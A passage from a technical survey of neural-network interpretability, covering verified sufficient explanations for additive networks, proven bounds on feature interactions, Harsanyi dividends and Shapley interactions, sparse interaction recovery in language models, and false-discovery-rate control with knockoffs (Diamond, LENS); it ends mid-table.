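The merged network also allows an efficient search for the smallest contrastive set. This search does not work with separate copies, because copies that disagree might flip the class even when no real input can.

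### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets with 8 to 30 features. They set ε to 0.1, which for continuous features is a tenth of a standard deviation. They trained networks with a component for every pair of features to test strong sufficiency, and networks with fewer pairs to test merging. The baselines were two versions of delete-and-verify, one with a fixed order and one that tries the least sensitive features first. In the table, each entry for size or time gives the new method's average, then the better baseline's. Sizes are percentages of all features, and times are seconds per prediction.

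| Dataset | All pairs: accuracy | Size | Time | Sparse: accuracy | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.4% | 25.7 / 45.2 | 63 / 2,200 | 86.5% | 19.5 / 23.7 | 867 / 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 92.3% | 33.5 / 36.3 | 61 / 1,137 | 91.6% | 23.5 / 29.1 | 243 / 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 98.3% | 4.0 / 2.7 | 127 / 3,082 | 98.3% | 1.6 / 1.7 | 46 / 166 |
| California Housing | 88.9% | 19.7 / 16.0 | 72 / 18 | 87.8% | 15.7 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 |
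| COMPAS | 67.4% | 50.6 / 39.9 | 26 / 1,806 | 68.0% | 19.7 / 23.7 | 40 / 168 |
| Diabetes | 72.7% | 10.2 / 9.8 | 38 / 142 | 72.7% | 8.8 / 9.7 | 69 / 59 |
| German Credit | 72.5% | 64.9 / 73.9 | 137 / 3,550 | 72.5% | 31.3 / 54.8 | 216 / 1,620 |
| Heart Disease | 85.3% | 29.1 / 27.1 | 131 / 2,766 | 85.3% | 18.9 / 24.5 | 183 / 921 |
| HELOC | 72.5% | 38.4 / 72.0 | 910 / 3,596 | 74.1% | 21.1 / 55.2 | 710 / 2,991 |

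With merging, the sets were smaller on all nine datasets, as the theorem predicts. The strongly sufficient sets were smaller on only four. The new methods were usually much faster, but delete-and-verify was faster on California Housing with both kinds of network, and slightly faster on Diabetes with the sparse one. These two datasets have only eight features each.

The comparison is uneven because many baseline runs hit a time limit of about an hour. With all pairs, the fixed-order baseline finished only 4 of 200 predictions on German Credit. VeriX+ performed better. On Adult, its sets were about the same size as the strongly sufficient ones (25.5% and 25.7% of the features), but it took a median of 332 seconds instead of 18 and solved 7,562 of the 9,769 cases instead of 9,665.

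The stricter definition makes the sets somewhat larger. On California Housing, the smallest ordinary sets found by exhaustive search averaged 1.26 features, compared with 1.57 for strong sufficiency. Another exact search, based on hitting sets, found an average of 1.17, although both searches finished on all 4,128 inputs and should have agreed. The discrepancy may arise because the experiments used α-CROWN by default, a verifier that propagates bounds without splitting regions and sometimes fails to prove a true statement. Such a failure can make a set larger than necessary but cannot make an insufficient set pass, so it is more certain that these sets are sufficient than that they are minimal.

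For one patient whom the network classified as free of heart disease, the strong method returned five features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, exercise-induced angina, the slope of the ST segment and thalassemia status. The sensitivity-guided baseline returned eight. Refaeli and colleagues write that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but they established this only for strongly sufficient sets. All five features are categorical. Continuous features, such as age and cholesterol, could vary by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so their absence from the explanation is only weak evidence about whether the network uses them. When the continuous features could vary over their full observed range, the average strongly sufficient set on this dataset grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

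Explanations quickly become harder to compute as groups get larger. On Bike Sharing, Refaeli and colleagues trained sparse networks with groups of up to two, three and four features, which merged into groups of at most four, five and six. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8% and then 93.0%. The average time per explanation rose from 243 to 914 seconds, and with groups of up to four, only 32% of predictions received an explanation within an hour.

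### Where the groups come from

All these proofs are about an additive network's prediction for one input, and they take the list of groups as given. The designer or a detector supplies that list, without proof that the same groups interact in the data.

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, introduced a pipeline called SIAN that takes the list from an ordinary network:

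1. Train an unrestricted network on the data.
2. Score single features, then pairs, then larger groups with a version of Archipelago, averaging over validation examples. Consider a larger group only if enough of its subsets, half of them in the experiments, have scores above a threshold.
3. Train an additive network with one component for each group that passes.

The second step avoids scoring every possible group, since 30 features can form more than a billion. In a model of bike rentals, the strongest pair was hour of day and working day. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, but on other days demand is steady through the afternoon. Enouen and Liu prove that the selection recovers exactly the true groups, but their proof covers only a simplified model of noisy data.

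Refaeli and colleagues applied SIAN to two of their datasets to check whether realistic groups stay small after merging. The merged groups did stay small, with at most four features each, and the method explained every prediction in about a minute on average. But the proofs apply to the new additive network, not to the original. The additive network was also less accurate, scoring 72.7% compared with the original's 75.3% on Diabetes, and 83.6% compared with 86.9% on Heart Disease. The test sets are small, so these gaps amount to four people out of 154 and two out of 61.

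Which interactions are selected also depends on the detector and the amount of data. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used several detectors to select eight interactions from 500 samples, then repeated the selection with fewer samples. With 400 samples, FAST, a standard detector for additive models, selected only 60% of its original interactions again on average, while the paper's own detector, TabDistill, selected 75%.

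Even with a fixed list, a component's output is not a reliable measure of an interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that effects can move between single-feature and pair components without changing any prediction. For example,

x1·x2 = (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1.

Two networks can compute the same function with different components. One could use x1·x2 as its pair component, while the other uses (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1) and puts the rest into single-feature components and the constant. At (0, 0), the pair component is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. Mixed differences avoid this problem because they are equal for both networks. Lengerich and colleagues solve it by keeping in the pair component only what single-feature components cannot express, but the result depends on the assumed distribution of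 the data.

### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy an additive network loses depends on the data. In the original experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, networks without interactions performed about as well as unrestricted ones at predicting deaths in intensive care (0.830 and 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and detecting credit fraud (0.980 and 0.978). Their error was 14% higher than that of unrestricted networks when predicting Californian house prices.

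Allowing interactions often narrows the gap with unrestricted networks. Enouen and Liu compared SIAN with unrestricted networks on seven datasets, and at least one SIAN network with groups of at most five features did better on five of them. In predicting the energy use of household appliances, the version without interactions had the lowest error, and the unrestricted network probably overfitted the training data. The unrestricted network did better on the two largest datasets. In detecting Higgs bosons, SIAN scored 0.771 without interactions and 0.802 with groups of up to five, while the unrestricted network scored 0.823. Refaeli and colleagues found modest gains from adding pairs: from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing, from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, and none on Heart Disease. They nevertheless describe networks with pairs as much more accurate.

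Additive models also compete well with other methods for tabular data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested one that uses smooth curves instead of neural networks. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a large benchmark.

Listing every pair of features becomes difficult when there are many features. For example, 700 features form about 245,000 pairs. *SCAN* (2026) uses this example and proposes a network that selects groups of features during training without listing them first. Images are harder still, because a classifier may need to combine hundreds of pixels at once. Enouen and Liu leave image and language models to future work.

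## Exact values and proven bounds for interaction scores

An additive network comes with a list of the interactions it can contain. Most networks that people want to explain are already trained and have no such list, but one can still prove that two of their features interact, or that they do not interact within some region. One can also compute interaction scores exactly or prove bounds on them.

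### Presence and absence

An interaction is easy to prove because one nonzero mixed difference is enough. For example, in the small network F = h1 − 4·h2, with h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) and h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3), x1 and x3 have a mixed difference of −16 at one set of four points. The proof does not depend on how the points were found, so a score without guarantees can suggest where to look.

Proving absence requires an argument about every possible move in a region. Let x1 lie between 1 and 4, x2 between 0 and 1, and x3 between 0 and 4. Interval bounds then give:

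- −x1 + x2 − x3 lies in [−8, 0], so h2 = 0.
- 2x1 + x3 lies in [2, 12], so h1 = 2x1 + x3.

The score is therefore 2x1 + x3 throughout the region, and no features interact there. CROWN-family verifiers already compute bounds like these for every neuron, and Refaeli and colleagues note that users can extract them. In a deeper network, two features cannot interact within a region if each unit that depends on both stays on or stays off throughout that region.

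This test can fail even when there is no interaction. For example, both units in ReLU(x1 + x3 − 4) − ReLU(4 − x1 − x3) switch on and off, but the expression always equals x1 + x3 − 4. A more general method bounds the mixed difference itself, which is the output of a larger network made of four copies of the original. The copies have to be bounded together. In the region above, each copy's score lies between 2 and 12, so bounding them separately only places the mixed difference in [−20, 20]. Linear bound propagation keeps each copy's formula, and the formulas cancel to exactly 0. There seem to be no published experiments that use a verifier to bound the mixed difference, although existing tools could probably do this for small networks.

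For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the weights give a bound on the interaction. If moving one feature changes a unit's input by p and moving the other changes it by q, the unit's mixed difference is at most the smaller of |p| and |q| in size. Multiplying each unit's limit by the size of its output weight and adding the results gives a limit for the whole network. If both features move by the same distance, this limit is the Neural Interaction Detection score times that distance, so the score gives a proven upper limit on the interaction but doesn't measure its actual size. For x1 and x3 the score was 5, so moving both by 4 produces a mixed difference of at most 20 in size. Leaving out h1, which never switches, lowers the limit to 16, the largest value that actually occurs.

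### Bounds on second derivatives

In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) bound the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for networks with smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid or SoftPlus. They compute two matrices, N and M, such that at every point of a region, the network's curvature in every direction lies between those of N and M. They use these bounds to enclose the set of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. The method does not apply to ReLU networks because ReLU is not smooth.

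The same bounds would limit interactions. If the curvature in every direction lies between −c and c, so does every mixed second derivative, and the mixed difference for two moves is at most c times the product of their lengths. Bounds that exclude zero would prove even more. Take the small network smoothed by SoftPlus with β = 1, and let x1 and x3 lie between 1.5 and 2 and x2 between 3 and 4. The mixed second derivative for x1 and x3 is

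2·s(2x1 + x3) − 4·s(−x1 + x2 − x3),

where s is the second derivative of SoftPlus. In this region the first argument lies in [4.5, 6] and the second in [−1, 1], so the expression lies between −1.00 and −0.76. The interaction is therefore negative everywhere in the region, which no number of separate evaluations could prove. But the proof is about the smoothed network, not the original one.

Four related papers bound a network's second derivatives or how fast they change, but none applies its bounds to feature interactions. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) bounds curvature to prove robustness, and mentions interpretation only as another possible use of its formula for the Hessian. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) bounds the whole Hessian for networks that compute polynomials. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed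 Neural Networks* (2023) bounds second derivatives with respect to a single variable, to check how well a network solves a differential equation. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds how fast the Hessian can change.

### Harsanyi dividends

If a network has few features, its behaviour on masked inputs can be broken down exactly. As before, v(T) is the score when only the features in T are present, here with baseline values for the rest. The Harsanyi dividend of a group S, also called its Möbius coefficient, is

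I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), with T running over all subsets of S.

The dividend of a single feature is the change from revealing it alone. The dividend of a pair is the mixed difference with all other features masked. For a larger group, the dividend is the group's effect minus the dividends of all its smaller subgroups.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) states the main theorem that, for every set T, v(T) equals the baseline score plus the dividends of all non-empty groups inside T. With n features, this sum reproduces the output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. It does so because the dividend of a group S is defined as v(S) minus the baseline score and the dividends of all smaller non-empty groups inside S, so adding them all up gives v(S). The match would be just as exact for a table of random numbers, so it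 is not evidence about how a network works.

The table gives the dividends of the small network at (1, 1, 3) for three baselines.

| Group | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 4, 0) | Baseline (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| x2 | −4 | 12 | 0 |
| x3 | 3 | 15 | −1 |
| x1, x2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Sum = F(x) − F(baseline) | 5 | 21 | −7 |

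A nonzero dividend proves that a group of features interacts, because the alternating sum is zero for any function without that interaction. The −4 in the first two columns therefore proves a three-way interaction using eight evaluations. A zero dividend does not rule out an interaction. Features x1 and x3 interact, but their dividend is zero in every column, and with the baseline (4, 4, 4) the network looks completely additive. The dividend of x2 and x3 changes sign between the first two baselines. All three columns are exact, but they describe different sets of eight inputs.

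A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares when each dividend is split equally among the members of its group. With the baseline at the origin, x1 gets 2 + 4/2 + 0/2 − 4/3 = 8/3, as before. The Shapley interaction index of a pair is the sum of the dividends of all groups that contain the pair, each divided by the group's size minus one. For x1 and x3 this gives 0 − 4/2 = −2.

### AND-OR interactions

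A dividend acts like a logical "and", because it contributes only if every feature in its group is present. This is an awkward way to describe features that can replace one another. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, therefore use a model that also has OR terms, which contribute if at least one of their features is present. They credit the proof that it matches every masked output to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024). The method splits each output v(T) into two parts, u_and(T) and u_or(T). The AND effects are the dividends of the first part, and the OR effects are

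I_or(S) = −Σ_T (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u_or(N without T), with T running over all subsets of S,

where N is the set of all features.

Every way of splitting the outputs gives an exact match, so the terms are not unique. Cheng and colleagues choose the split that minimises the sum of the absolute effects, which tends to leave few large terms. For the small network with the baseline (0, 4, 0), the effects in the pure AND model are 6, 12, 15, −8 and −4, and their absolute sum is 45. Another model reproduces the same eight outputs with an absolute sum of 29. Its effects are 6 for x1, 3 for x3, 12 for "x2 or x3", 4 for "x2 and x3" and −4 for all three together. The AND effect of x2 and x3 is −8 in the first model and +4 in the second, so its sign depends on the choice of model as well as on the baseline.

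These models are useful because a few terms are often enough. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, selected 9 or 10 parts of each input, such as image patches or words, and computed all the interactions among them. For 10 parts there are 2,048 possible effects. On average, 10 to 79 effects were large, depending on the network. The 100 largest predicted the outputs on all the masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports 50 to 150 interactions per input for language models.

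Theorems about this sparsity depend on conditions that have to be checked for each network, so sparsity in a particular network is mostly an empirical finding. Ren and colleagues assume, among other things, that groups above a certain size have no effect. Zhang and colleagues instead require the average output to rise smoothly as more features are revealed. Their limit on the number of large terms also depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel, which they measured but did not derive.

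Some architectures, however, guarantee sparsity by design. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node of a graph, such as an atom in a molecule, from the nodes within a few steps of it. If the network then adds up or averages these vectors and applies a linear output layer, its score is a sum of terms that each depend on a single neighbourhood. Only groups of nodes that fit inside one neighbourhood can therefore have a nonzero dividend. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses this to skip all other groups. For a molecule with 30 atoms, computing the exact interactions took 7,693 runs of the network instead of about a billion. The shortcut fails if the output layer is nonlinear, because interactions can then reach beyond the neighbourhoods.

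### Verified SHAP

For most networks with more than about 20 features, evaluating every masked input takes too much time or memory. Verified SHAP, by Boetius and colleagues, avoids this by bounding the network's output on many masked inputs at once. The Shapley value of feature i averages its contributions v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) over sets T of other features, called coalitions. The algorithm divides these coalitions into branches. In each branch, some features are always present, others are always absent, and the rest are undecided.

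To bound the contribution of feature i within a branch, the algorithm lets each undecided feature take any value between its baseline and its observed value, and propagates bounds through the network. This covers every coalition in the branch, along with blends that correspond to no coalition, so the bounds are valid but may be loose. It then multiplies them by the total weight of the branch. If s features are decided and r of them are present, this weight is

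Λ = 1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)),

so there is no need to list the coalitions. Adding up the weighted lower bounds gives a lower limit for the Shapley value, and the upper bounds give an upper limit. To tighten the limits, the algorithm splits a branch on an undecided feature.

Take x1 in the small network at (1, 1, 3), with the baseline at the origin and the tightest possible bounds in each branch:

1. At first there is one branch. The contribution of x1 lies in [2, 6], so its Shapley value does too.
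2. Split on x3. If x3 is present, the contribution is 2 whether or not x2 is present. If x3 is absent, it lies in [2, 6]. Each branch has weight 1/2, so the Shapley value lies in [2, 4].
3. Split the second branch on x2. The contribution is 6 if x2 is present (weight 1/6) and 2 if it is absent (weight 1/3). The Shapley value is 2/2 + 6/6 + 2/3 = 8/3.

The first branch in step 2 never had to be split, and avoiding such splits makes the method practical. The algorithm always reaches the exact value eventually, because it can keep splitting branches until each contains a single coalition. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but a single branch is enough for a linear model.

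Boetius and colleagues tested ten inputs per dataset with a time limit of 600 seconds. Plain enumeration was faster with up to 20 features but ran out of memory with more. The table gives median times for four of the larger datasets. The first two time columns are for bounds that differ from their midpoint by at most 10% or 1% of the network's output.

| Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
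|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| 27 | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
| 30 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| 60 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

The number of features does not reliably predict how hard the computation is. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the algorithm found no tight bounds. But for a handwritten digit divided into 64 blocks of pixels, it found the exact values in 34 seconds, because many coalitions had the same score. The type of activation also affects the running time. On one dataset, the algorithm took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network.

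Sampling produces a single estimate much faster, but without a margin of error. Running a popular estimator 100 times to measure the spread of its estimates took longer than Verified SHAP on two of the three datasets compared. Researchers can also use the exact values to test estimators on networks where enumeration is impossible.

### Could the same method bound interactions?

Boetius and colleagues leave Shapley interactions to future work, but most of their method seems to carry over, although this is an inference from the formulas and not a published result. In the interaction index of two features, each subset of the other n − 2 features has the same weight as in an ordinary Shapley value with n − 1 features. The formula for Λ therefore still holds, with r and s counted among the other n − 2 features. The mixed difference of two features replaces the contribution of one, and bound propagation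 can enclose this difference too. The algorithm still terminates for the same reason. Larger groups work the same way, as the general formula for the index given by Muschalik and colleagues shows.

For x1 and x3 in the small network, with the baseline at the origin, the mixed difference is −4·x2 for x2 between 0 and 1. The first branch gives bounds of −4 and 0. Splitting on x2 gives −4 at x2 = 1 and 0 at x2 = 0, each with weight 1/2, so the index is exactly −2.

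A mixed difference involves four runs of the network instead of two, which probably makes the bounds looser. There are also many more scores to compute, since 60 features form 1,770 pairs. Verified SHAP can already bound the score v(T) once per branch and reuse the result for every feature. Reusing the same bounds for every pair could save some of this work.

Bounds that exclude zero would prove that the two features interact, but an index of exactly zero would not rule out an interaction. For F = x1·x2·(x3 − ½), with each feature at 1 and the baseline at 0, the mixed difference of x1 and x2 is −½ without x3 and +½ with it. These values cancel, so the index is zero even though x1 and x2 interact in both cases.

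Another way to make the computation tractable is to replace the network with a tensor network, a structured function that allows fast exact sums. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) fits a tensor network to the model's behaviour near an input. As with the trees in ProxySHAP, the resulting interaction scores are exact for the substitute but may differ from those of the original model.

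### Finding sparse interactions in language models

A prompt can contain hundreds of words, too many for any of the exact methods so far. But if only a few groups of words matter, relatively few masked prompts may be enough to find them. Researchers use ideas from group testing, which began as a way to find infections among soldiers with fewer tests by pooling their blood samples. A masked prompt is like a pooled test because its score is the sum of the dividends of all groups that remain unmasked.

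*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) proves that if exactly K dividends are nonzero and each involves at most t of n features, about K·t·log n queries can recover them all. The theorem assumes that the interacting groups are placed at random, and the probability of success approaches 1 only as n grows without limit. Neither condition is realistic for a sentence, where neighbouring words often interact.

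In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) remove the need for random placement with an algorithm that chooses each query based on the previous answers. It starts with the sum of all the dividends, masks some features to split this sum in two, and keeps splitting every nonzero part until each contains a single group. For s nonzero dividends of groups with at most d features, the number of queries grows as s·d·log(n/d), and the paper proves that no method can do much better. The recovery is exact for any n, as long as no set of nonzero dividends adds up to zero. Otherwise the algorithm might discard a part whose dividends cancel.

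That assumption holds almost surely for random numbers, but the small network violates it. With the baseline at the origin, x2 has the dividend −4 and the pair x1 and x2 has the dividend 4. If the algorithm separates these two dividends from the rest, it finds a sum of zero and misses both. They have to cancel because, at this input, x2 has no effect once x1 is present. The same happens whenever one feature completely switches off the effect of another, which ReLU units do very often.

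Real language models also have many small dividends instead of exact zeros. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method designed for this case. It represents the output with parity terms, which are +1 when an even number of a group's words are masked and −1 when an odd number are. Small errors stay small in this representation, whereas computing dividends directly can amplify them. The method chooses masks using a pattern from error-correcting codes, so that the changes in the output can be used to identify which words belong to an important group, even with some noise.

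SPEX works for inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences. On questions about long texts, it recovered more of the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer than earlier interaction methods did. In another test, GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley was heading away from five people, and had to say whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. It answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the well-known original version.

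None of these results has a recovery guarantee. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work and warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Like ProxySHAP, it reads the interactions off decision trees fitted to the masked outputs. This works well if important large groups contain important subgroups. In two tests, more than 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one word from an important group were also important. But the trees may miss a group whose words matter only together. Butler and colleagues choose the number of masks using a rule inspired by theorems on sparse signals, though they call those theorems "not directly applicable".

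Both methods are instead tested on new random masks, 10,000 per input for SPEX and 1,000 for ProxySPEX. A good result shows that the simplified model is accurate on average over such masks. However, if each word is hidden with probability one half, only about one mask in a billion leaves a given group of 30 words intact. An interaction among all 30 would almost never show up in the test, yet it would be active in the unmasked prompt that the user wants to explain.

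## Controlling the share of false interactions found in data

A proof about one trained network cannot show which interactions matter for the outcome in the population the data came from, because the network may have learned an interaction from noise. A statistical method can instead limit the share of its findings that are false, on average over repeated studies.

Limiting the share of false interactions is useful when follow-up experiments are expensive. Yang Lu, who helped develop the method Diamond, says in UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* that biologists may be able to afford to test ten gene interactions, but usually not 100 or 1,000.

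Let S be the set of true interactions and Ŝ the set that a method reports. The false discovery proportion is

FDP = (number of pairs in Ŝ that are not in S) / (number of pairs in Ŝ),

or 0 if the list is empty. The false discovery rate, FDR, is the expected value of FDP if one repeated the whole study with new data and a newly trained model. The user chooses a target q, such as 0.2, and the method tries to keep the FDR at or below it.

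If the data contain no interactions, every reported pair is false, so the FDP is 1 whenever the list is not empty. The FDR is then the probability of reporting any pair. With a target FDR of 0.2, the method must return an empty list in at least 80% of such studies.

The FDR that Diamond controls is an average over a list of interactions, although UW-Madison describes the rate attached to each interaction as an estimate of the odds that it is wrong. Suppose a list contains eight pairs that each have a 5% chance of being false and two that each have an 80% chance. On average two of the ten are false, which meets a target of 0.2, but a laboratory that tests one of the last two will probably find that it is false. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a particular finding is false. *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) proposes estimating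 it because of concerns about the average that methods like Diamond control.

### Artificial copies as controls

Most methods of controlling the FDR start from p-values, but Chen and colleagues know of no way to compute meaningful p-values for interactions in neural networks. Diamond instead uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that serve as negative controls. The copies X̃ must satisfy two conditions:

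- Swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of (X, X̃) unchanged.
- Given the original features X, the copies carry no further information about the outcome Y.

The second condition holds automatically if the program that makes the copies never looks at the outcome. The first is harder to meet. For features with a joint Gaussian distribution, mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, one can draw the copies from

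X̃ given X ~ N(X − DΣ⁻¹X, 2D − DΣ⁻¹D),

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries s_j. Each copy then has the same correlations with the other features as its original does, but its covariance with the original itself is lower by s_j.

The larger s_j is, the easier it is to tell a feature from its copy, but correlations between features limit how large it can be. A common choice is the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two uncorrelated features with variance 1, s_j is 1 and each copy is independent of its original. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1 and s_j is 0.2. Each copy then has a correlation of 0.8 with its original, so it is hard to use a model to determine which of them matters.

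The original use of knockoffs was to select single features. A model receives the features and their copies, and W_j is the importance of feature j minus the importance of its copy. If the feature is irrelevant, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W_j ≤ −t therefore indicates how many irrelevant ones have W_j ≥ t. The method selects all features above the smallest t for which

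(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

With ten features above t and one below −t, the ratio is 2/10, which meets a target of 0.2. A theorem guarantees that this procedure controls the FDR for any sample size if the copies satisfy both conditions exactly. It assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features, and it holds even if the model is poor. But a poor model finds fewer of the relevant features, because, as *SelectPFN* (2026) notes, the procedure's power depends entirely on the importance scores. (Power is the share of the true findings that a method detects.)

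### From single features to pairs

Diamond, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in September 2025, adapts this idea to pairs:

1. Generate a copy of each of the p features without using the outcome.
2. Train a model on all 2p inputs. In neural networks, an extra first layer combines each feature with its copy, using weights that start out equal and compete during training.
3. Compute an importance score e_i for each input and an interaction score e_ij for each pair. For neural networks, Diamond uses Expected Hessians, a variant of Integrated Hessians that averages over many baselines.
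4. Remove the part of e_ij that the two inputs' individual effects can explain.
5. Use the pairs that contain copies to choose a cut-off.

The fourth step corrects for the tendency of interaction scores to favour features that are each important alone. Chen and colleagues assume that every interaction score e_ij is the sum of a non-additive effect s_ij, random noise and a part that has nothing to do with interaction:

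A_ij = u_i(e_i) + u_j(e_j) + b_ij.

Here u_i and u_j convert the single-feature scores to the scale of the interaction scores, and b_ij is a bias that depends on which inputs are in the pair but not on the predictions. Diamond estimates A_ij by minimising

Σ w_ij · (e_ij − A_ij)²

over all pairs, and takes what is left of each score as s_ij. For example, if a pair scores 5 and the fitted A_ij is 3, then s_ij is 2. The weights w_ij are meant to focus the fit on pairs whose features are important individually.

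For the cut-off, let O(t) be the number of pairs of original features with s_ij ≥ t, K(t) the number of pairs with at least one copy, and KK(t) the number of pairs of two copies. Diamond chooses the smallest t for which

(K(t) − 2·KK(t)) / O(t) ≤ q.

The numerator estimates the number of false pairs among the originals. Let c be the number of false pairs with two irrelevant features, and a the number with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Replacing one or both features of a pair of the first kind by copies gives three other versions, and all four should reach the cut-off equally often, so the expected number of pairs with copies is 3c, of which c contain two. In a pair of the second kind, only the irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its copy, so the expected number of additional pairs with one copy is a. K is therefore about a + 3c and KK is about c, so K − 2·KK is about a +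 c, the number of false pairs. For example, if 40 original pairs and 12 pairs with copies reach the cut-off, and 3 of the 12 contain two copies, the estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 false pairs, or 15% of the list. The formula comes from mass spectrometry, where researchers use decoy sequences to estimate how many of the linked pairs of protein fragments they detect are false.

### The ten test functions

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on the ten synthetic functions that Tsang and colleagues had used for Neural Interaction Detection. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, half for training and half for testing, and 30 independent features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, only ten of which affected the outcome. A pair counted as a true interaction if its features occurred in the same interaction term, so x8·x9·x10 contributed three true pairs. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times,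 with a target of 0.2 for the expected share of false interactions among those reported.

Diamond kept the average false share below the target with every type of model. It detected the most true interactions with ordinary feedforward networks and a transformer designed for tables. It detected fewer with convolutional networks, which suit images better than tables, and with factorization machines, which model pairs through simple products. Chen and colleagues credit the competing weights in the first layer for the good results, but their convolutional networks had this layer too, so these weights cannot be the whole explanation.

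Without the fourth step, the share of false interactions exceeded the target. Pairs of original features often contain two features that are individually important, while copies have no individual effect on the outcome. Non-interacting pairs of originals therefore had higher raw scores than pairs with copies, so the copies led to an underestimate of the number of false pairs. Removing the individual effects made the two score distributions more similar.

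Three simpler methods also failed to control the FDR. One treated a pair as reliable if both of its features were individually reliable, which does not test for an interaction. The other two computed p-values by permutation and applied standard corrections for multiple tests. One of these corrections, Benjamini–Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence between the tests, so the problem is probably in the p-values.

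Gao and Sun (2026) show another difficulty with p-values that come from retraining a model in *Beyond Interaction Scores*. After B retrainings, a p-value based on ranks cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). Reporting three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 features would therefore take about 63,000 retrainings. With 100 retrainings, no pair passed the multiple-testing correction in any of their 440 runs. When they replaced the ranks with a normal approximation, the same test reported an average of 74 pairs for a function with three interactions.

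Chen and colleagues also tried deliberately bad copies, made by shuffling each feature's values across the samples. The false share stayed below the target and power fell. This test does not support their conclusion that Diamond is robust to invalid knockoffs. Shuffling destroys the correlations between features, but these features had none, so the shuffled copies still satisfied both conditions, apart from chance correlations in the sample. Three alternative programs for generating copies also performed well, but independent features are the easiest case for them too.

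### Where the proof stops

The knockoff theorem applies to single features, and Chen and colleagues do not extend it to Diamond's feature pairs. The cut-off controls the share of false interactions only if, after the removal step, false pairs of original features score similarly to pairs that include a knockoff copy. No theorem guarantees that the regression makes these scores similar, so the evidence for it comes from simulations.

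The derivation of the cut-off also does not cover false pairs in which both features affect the outcome but do not interact. A copy has no effect of its own, so neither feature in such a pair is interchangeable with its copy. Only the removal step protects against these false pairs.

Another problem is that Diamond's FDR is at least 0.25, whatever the target, when the outcome is pure noise and the scoring treats originals and copies alike. Originals and copies are then interchangeable, so the highest-scoring pair consists of two originals in a quarter of studies. In those studies, no pair with a copy reaches a cut-off at that score, so the estimated number of false pairs is 0 and Diamond reports the pair. The single-feature method avoids this by adding 1 to the numerator, but Diamond's published formula lacks this term.

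Gao and Sun's tests show that the problem also occurs in practice. They ran Diamond's official code with boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and with a neural network, and compared the results with those of their own method, LENS. The table gives the average false share, followed by power where true interactions existed. The ten functions have 30 features and the other datasets have 50.

| Data | Diamond, trees | Diamond, network | LENS, trees | LENS, network |
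|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten test functions | 0.07 / 0.31 | 0.10 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.66 |
| Three interactions | 0.18 / 0.93 | 0.14 / 0.93 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
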